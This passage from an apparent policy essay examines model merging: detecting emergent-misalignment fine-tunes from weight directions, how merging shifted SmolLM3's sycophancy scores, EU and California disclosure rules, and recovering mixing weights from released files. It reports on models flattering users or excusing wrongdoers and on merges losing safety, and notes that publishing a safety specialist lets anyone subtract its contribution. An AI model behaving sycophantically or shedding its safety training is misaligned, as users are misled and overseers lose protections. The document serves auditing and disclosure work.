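A simpler version needs only the weights. Fierro and Roger measured the cosine similarity between a fine-tune's weight difference and their "evil" direction. With a few odd exceptions, this identified the fine-tunes that had used data known to cause emergent misalignment. They did this without finding any prompt on which the model misbehaved. An outsider with a merged model and its public starting model could take the same measurement without knowing the merge recipe. The projection onto a trait direction is linear, so if two ingredients have projections of 0.6 and −0.2, an equal merge has 0.2 and a merge with 80% of the first has 0.44. But behaviour need not follow the projection. The misaligned adapters, for example, lost nearly all their broad misalignment at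 an equal mix.

### Three sycophancy scores for SmolLM3

No published study appears to have made the full comparison, but one set of measurements comes close. Yang, Zehr and colleagues wanted to know which training stage makes models sycophantic, so they tested every public checkpoint of SmolLM3. Those include the soup of preference-trained checkpoints, a long-context checkpoint, and the released model, which they describe as a linear merge of the two. Hugging Face has therefore published what seem to be both ingredients, which its announcement left unclear. (Another caption in the same paper gives the long-context checkpoint a different role, so its identity is not quite certain.)

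The table compares the released model with the components merged to make it. The fourth column shows what the released model would score if its score were the average of the components' scores, weighted 0.9 and 0.1. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Long-context checkpoint | Preference-trained soup | 90/10 average of scores | Released merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
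| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 50.6 | 48.0 | 48.3 | 42.6 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 80.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| Offers emotional validation in reply to requests for advice | 60.8 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| Sides with a poster whom an online community judged at fault | 9.2 | 54.2 | 49.7 | 65.6 |
| Tells both parties to a dispute that they did nothing wrong | 0.3 | 47.0 | 42.3 | 60.5 |

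The scores for opinions and validation barely changed. The other three moved well outside the range of the two merged checkpoints, in opposite directions. The merge made the model better at standing by a correct answer, by 5.4 points, as much as preference training had. It also made the model more likely to excuse people who had behaved badly. Preference training had cut that rate from 81.7% to 54.2%, and the merge reversed about two fifths of the improvement, although the older checkpoint made up only a tenth of the merge.

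The reported margins of error are about two points, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the larger shifts. But the moral tests require a one-word verdict, and many posts may be so close to the line between the two words that a small shift changes the answer. The long-context checkpoint almost always chose the harsher verdict, much as the base model did, which suggests a preference for one label more than a judgment about the poster. A difference in prompt format between the stored checkpoints and the released model could also shift the scores. Anyone with the two public checkpoints could rule this out by rebuilding the merge and testing all three models in the same way.

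In another merge made for ordinary reasons, *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) combined Google's Gemma 3 assistant with a model trained on Chichewa or Māori, and found that bias and toxicity stayed close to the original assistant's. The formula starts from the base model and adds α times the assistant's change from it and β times the Chichewa or Māori model's change. If α is near 1, the merge keeps nearly everything the assistant learned in post-training, which could explain why this merge kept Gemma's safety while the merges with a base model lost it.

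Even an unchanged average can hide differences in which questions a model gives way on. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages and recorded which of 240 moral questions each checkpoint gave way on when a user disagreed. Models trained from the same base by different routes gave way on different questions, even when their overall rates were similar. For the smaller Tülu 3 model, using the checkpoint after preference training to predict where the final model would give way removed 85% of the prediction error, after controlling for how each checkpoint answered without pressure. Using a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%.

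Merges often combine models like these, so a merge could change which questions a model gives way on without changing the total number, much as a steady benchmark average can hide forgetting. Tests before and after a merge should therefore record the answer to each question, which requires no extra testing once the models have answered them.

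## What disclosure rules ask about merging, and what a full recipe would show

Comparing a merged model question by question with the models that went into it requires copies of all of them, which outsiders rarely have. Several laws now require developers to document how they built their models, but those in the EU and California concentrate on training data. Only one EU text mentions combining weights, in an annex on how to count computing power.

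### The EU's public summary of training data

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover data from every stage, "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning". The training data of each ingredient model shaped the released weights, so it should appear somewhere in the summary.

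The field closest to merging is "Model dependencies". If a model results from modifying "one or more general-purpose AI models already placed on the Union market", the provider must name those models. This wording plausibly covers a merge of two public models, though the provider wouldn't have to give each model's share. It doesn't cover unreleased models, such as the twelve specialists Cohere merged into Command A.

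The Commission requires a provider that trains a model on text from another of its own models to give information about that other model, even if that model was never released. Under this rule, Meta would have to describe the code specialist that generated training answers for Llama 3, but Cohere would not have to mention the code specialist whose weights it averaged into Command A. Yet averaging in a specialist's weights affects the final model at least as directly as training on the specialist's answers.

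Providers also don't have to disclose the exact mix of their data. For text, they choose one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. One summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for each. Hugging Face could release a second SmolLM3 that merged its two ingredients 50/50 instead of 90/10, and the same summary would be correct for both. Changing the merge shares wouldn't require an update either, because only further training on additional data does.

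These omissions make sense for some of the summary's purposes. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her book doesn't need the mixing weights, which may dilute the book's influence but don't change whether it was used. But the Commission also wants researchers to be able to study a model's limitations and the risks associated with its data. The mixing weights matter for that, since the same data can produce models that refuse at different rates. The Commission decided to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models" confidential.

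Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 came out in 2024, so their developers may not have to publish one until then.

### Documentation for regulators

The AI Act also requires most providers to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies comply, and its *Model Documentation Form* lists what they should record. None of the form's fields mentions merging or averaging. The closest is "Design specifications of the training process", where a provider describes the main stages, methods and design choices in about 400 words. The example in that field is a model trained in two steps, pretraining and training on human preferences, with no merge. In another field, "Decision rationale", the provider explains in about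 200 words how and why it made its key choices.

A conscientious developer would mention a merge in these fields. But a sentence as short as Meta's on Llama 3 would probably pass as a general description, and a developer could decide that averaging was too minor to include. A completed form that doesn't mention merging is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't merge.

Only national regulators and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can request the two fields, and they must keep the answers confidential. Companies that build products on the model don't receive the answers. A firm building a health chatbot would learn the model's architecture, licence and types of training data, but not that a quarter of its weights came from a specialist model trained on medical conversations.

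The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking these rules since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office could ask about merging in a later request if it needed the answers to check compliance.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Developers of exempt models must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but not an account of how they trained it. Weights give no obvious sign of a merge, so these developers can comply without revealing one. Models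 don't qualify if their licences forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users, which probably rules out Command A and Llama 3.

### Counting the compute behind a merge

The AI Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and providers of such models have extra duties. Merging first appears in the guidelines' annex, where the Commission expects a provider that creates a model through "model weight merging or model weight averaging" to count the compute used to train the weights it combined.

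Merging can change a model's legal status. Suppose pretraining took 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training each of six specialists took another 0.2 × 10²⁴. A single specialist released alone would total 9.2 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, but a merge of all six would total 9.0 + 6 × 0.2, or 10.2 × 10²⁴, above it. This counts the shared pretraining once, which seems the sensible reading. A real provider would have some leeway in such a close case, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%.

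Some of the compute behind a merge doesn't count toward the total. Providers can leave out the compute used for reward models, including averaged ones like Meta's. They can also leave out evaluations and exploratory experiments that only informed their staff. Rejected candidates for a model soup are probably experiments of this kind, though the Commission doesn't use them as an example.

The rule doesn't require providers to record mixing weights, but they can't follow it without knowing which training runs went into the model. The Commission also expects them to document the assumptions behind their estimates. A company near the threshold therefore needs a list of those training runs.

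The guidelines are a poor fit when someone other than the original developer merges the models. A company that modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It reasons that modifying a model typically means training it on more data. Merging needs no new data and almost no compute, but it can still make a model much less safe, as the Gemma merges showed. It's unclear whether the company should count the compute earlier developers used to train the ingredients. If it shouldn't, practically no merge of finished models would reach the threshold. Even a company that did become a provider would have to summarise only the data it used for the modification,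 and for a merge there may be none.

### California's laws and voluntary disclosure

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training datasets, including the sources, size and any cleaning or processing. They must do so again when they release an update that materially changes how the system performs. A merge could be such an update, but the developer would post the same list of datasets as before.

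SB 53, which California passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses, and the largest companies must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither law requires a developer to describe a merge. If merging made a model more dangerous, a risk assessment might reveal the danger without showing that merging caused it.

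Researchers have also tried to encourage disclosure by scoring companies on it. The first edition of their Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, gave credit for disclosing every stage of a model's development. A developer could list a merge as one of those stages without disclosing which checkpoints or models it combined, or in what proportions.

Hugging Face, which hosts a large number of public merges, has the most specific field for disclosing them. Uploaders describe a model in a model card, whose header has a "base_model" field. They can list several base models there and label the relationship a merge, rather than a fine-tune, an adapter or a quantized copy (a version stored with less precise numbers). This links the merge to its ingredients, but the field is optional and has no place for mixing weights. MergeKit, the tool Ai2 used to build soups for Tülu 3, partly makes up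 for this by saving a configuration file alongside the merged model that lists the ingredients, the merging rule and the mixing weights. A private ingredient may appear in that file only as a folder name on the developer's computer.

### A minimal merge record

A complete record would need eight items.

| Item | What the developer records | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | A name and a hash for each | Checking that a file is the one the developer merged |
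| Data and seeds | Datasets, random seed and settings for each ingredient | Retraining a lost ingredient, and choosing which subjects to test |
| Mixing weights | The share of each ingredient, by layer if it varies | Rebuilding the merge and trying other shares |
| Merging rule | For example a plain average, or TIES with its thresholds | Rebuilding merges that aren't simple averages |
| Place in the pipeline | The training stages before and after the merge | Finding the step at which a disposition changed |
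| Selection test | The benchmarks and how much each one counted | Seeing which behaviours could affect the choice |
| Rejected candidates | Their number, shares and scores | Correcting for luck and seeing what the developer turned down |
| Behaviour tests | Answers from every ingredient and the merge to the same prompts | Measuring what the merge changed |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The *Model Documentation Form* already suggests a hash as proof of a released model's authenticity, and developers could also provide hashes for the ingredients of a merge.

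Removing one ingredient from a weighted average takes surprisingly little information. If ingredient j had a share λⱼ, the merge without it, with the other shares scaled up to fill the gap, is

θ_without j = (θ_merged − λⱼθⱼ)/(1 − λⱼ).

An outsider who wants to know what a medical specialist model did to a merged model needs only the merged model, the specialist and its share of the merge, because the other ingredients don't appear in the formula. This works only if the developer did no further training after the merge.

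If every ingredient is available, outsiders can also vary the shares. For two ingredients, eleven mixtures cover λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and testing each on 1,000 prompts takes 11,000 answers. For six ingredients, steps of 0.1 allow 3,003 mixtures, so removing one ingredient at a time is more practical, as Cohere did for its benchmark scores.

Behaviour tests at each stage show where a disposition changed. In a hypothetical pipeline like Command A's, for example, the developer could ask the model the same borderline medical questions at every stage.

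| Stage | Questions refused | Change |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 30% | – |
| Six specialists, average weighted by share | 33% | +3 |
| First merge | 45% | +12 |
| Six retrained specialists, average weighted by share | 46% | +1 |
| Second merge | 44% | −2 |
| After final polishing | 36% | −8 |

Someone who tested only the general assistant and the finished model would see a six-point rise and might blame the specialists' training data. But the largest change came from the first merge, and polishing reversed much of it. SmolLM3's sycophancy scores allow the same comparison for a single merge.

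Outsiders who know how many candidates a developer rejected can estimate how much luck raised the winning score. If a developer tries 20 equally good mixtures, and each score has a standard error of one point, the winner's score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. A list of the rejected candidates would also show whether the developer turned down a mixture that was slightly worse at coding but much safer.

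The record itself would be short, but the checkpoints that go into the merge take more space. At two bytes per weight, one copy of SmolLM3 is about 6 gigabytes, and the twelve Command A specialists would come to about 2.7 terabytes.

### Recovering the mixing weights from the files

If the ingredients are public, an outsider can check a claimed recipe, or find an undisclosed one, from the weights alone. Take two ingredients with three weights each, A = (1, 2, 0) and B = (0, 1, 1), and a released model M = (0.9, 1.9, 0.1). A merge with share λ of A has the weights B + λ(A − B). The value of λ that comes closest to M, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared errors, is

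λ = (M − B)·(A − B) / ‖A − B‖².

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries of M − B and A − B, and the denominator is the sum of the squared entries of A − B. Since A − B = (1, 1, −1) and M − B = (0.9, 0.9, −0.9), λ = 2.7/3 = 0.9. Substituting 0.9 gives exactly M.

Suppose the released model's third weight is 0.4 instead of 0.1. The formula gives λ = 2.4/3 = 0.8, and the closest merge is (0.8, 1.8, 0.2), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1, 0.2). This error suggests that something besides A and B contributed, either another ingredient or later training, so the estimate of λ is unreliable. For example, the developer may have merged with λ = 0.9, as before, and then done more training that raised the third weight by 0.3. An analyst who suspects a particular third ingredient can add it to the calculation, which should remove the error if the guess is right.

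The test is much stronger on real models, because billions of weights would almost never all fit one value of λ by accident. A true merge will still leave a small error, since developers often store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds each one by up to about 0.4%. An analyst can check whether rounding explains the error by rebuilding the merge, rounding it the same way and comparing the files.

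Repeating the calculation for each layer gives clues to the merging rule. An ordinary average has the same λ in every layer. An error confined to some layers suggests a layer-by-layer repair such as SafeMERGE. TIES leaves many weights exactly where they were before fine-tuning. Interpolating along an arc, as in WARP, gives shares that add up to more than 1, such as 0.71 each for an even mix of two equally long changes at right angles.

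SmolLM3 would be a good first case, since Hugging Face seems to have published both ingredients. The calculation could confirm the 0.9 share and show which long-context checkpoint went into the merge. It wouldn't work for Llama 3 or Command A, whose ingredients are private, and Cohere's polishing of Command A would leave an error even if its ingredients were public. Qwen2's merging happened inside the optimizer, so there is no single λ to recover. When two ingredients are nearly identical, such as neighbouring pretraining checkpoints, the method can estimate their combined share much better than either share alone.

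### Objections to disclosure

**Outsiders can't test a recipe without its ingredients.** If Cohere published two lists of six numbers, nobody outside the company could check them or see what other numbers would have produced. The lists would still be useful, for example if they showed that the safety specialist's share had halved between two versions. Developers could also publish a hash of each ingredient and give the files to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could confirm the recipe by rebuilding the released weights from files with matching hashes. This works even if training followed the merge, as long as the developer saved the merged model before that training began.

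A merge recipe is mainly useful for finding the cause of a behaviour after a test has revealed it. Someone who sees that a model has become more flattering can rebuild it without one ingredient and test it again. But a recipe doesn't let anyone predict behaviour in advance. Nobody could have worked out SmolLM3's sycophancy scores, or the sharp drop in the adapters' broad misalignment, from the mixing weights.

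**Recipes may reveal trade secrets.** The mixing weights reveal a company's priorities, but competitors could gain far more from the ingredient models. With a code specialist and its starting weights, a competitor could extract the weight difference and add it to another model built from the same base. Publishing ingredients could also be unsafe. If a developer released its safety specialist and that specialist's share, anyone with the merged weights could use the formula above to subtract the specialist's contribution. For an open model the extra risk is modest, because people can already fine-tune away its refusals. Releasing a specialist that never had safety training would be a risk even if the merged model stayed private.

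These are good reasons for giving the public less information than regulators. The Commission already requires more detail about public datasets than about commercially licensed ones. A similar rule for merging could require developers to publish the number of ingredients, the subject of each, their shares and the behaviour tests. Developers could give the ingredients themselves, their data and the rejected candidates to the AI Office, which already has to protect trade secrets.

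Testing the final model may matter more than disclosing its recipe, because users deal only with the released model, and a developer could publish a complete and accurate recipe for a harmful one. If a regulator could require only one of the two, thorough tests would be the better choice. But the recipe makes the tests better, because testers can use its list of ingredients to choose which subjects to ask about. Keeping a recipe also takes little work, since the merging software can record most of it automatically.

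How much developers document should depend on the merge. Meta may have made up to eighteen merges while developing Llama 3, and a full record of each would be a burden. One sentence giving the spacing between checkpoints and each one's share is enough for an average of the last six checkpoints of a pretraining run. Developers should record all eight items when they merge models post-trained on different data.
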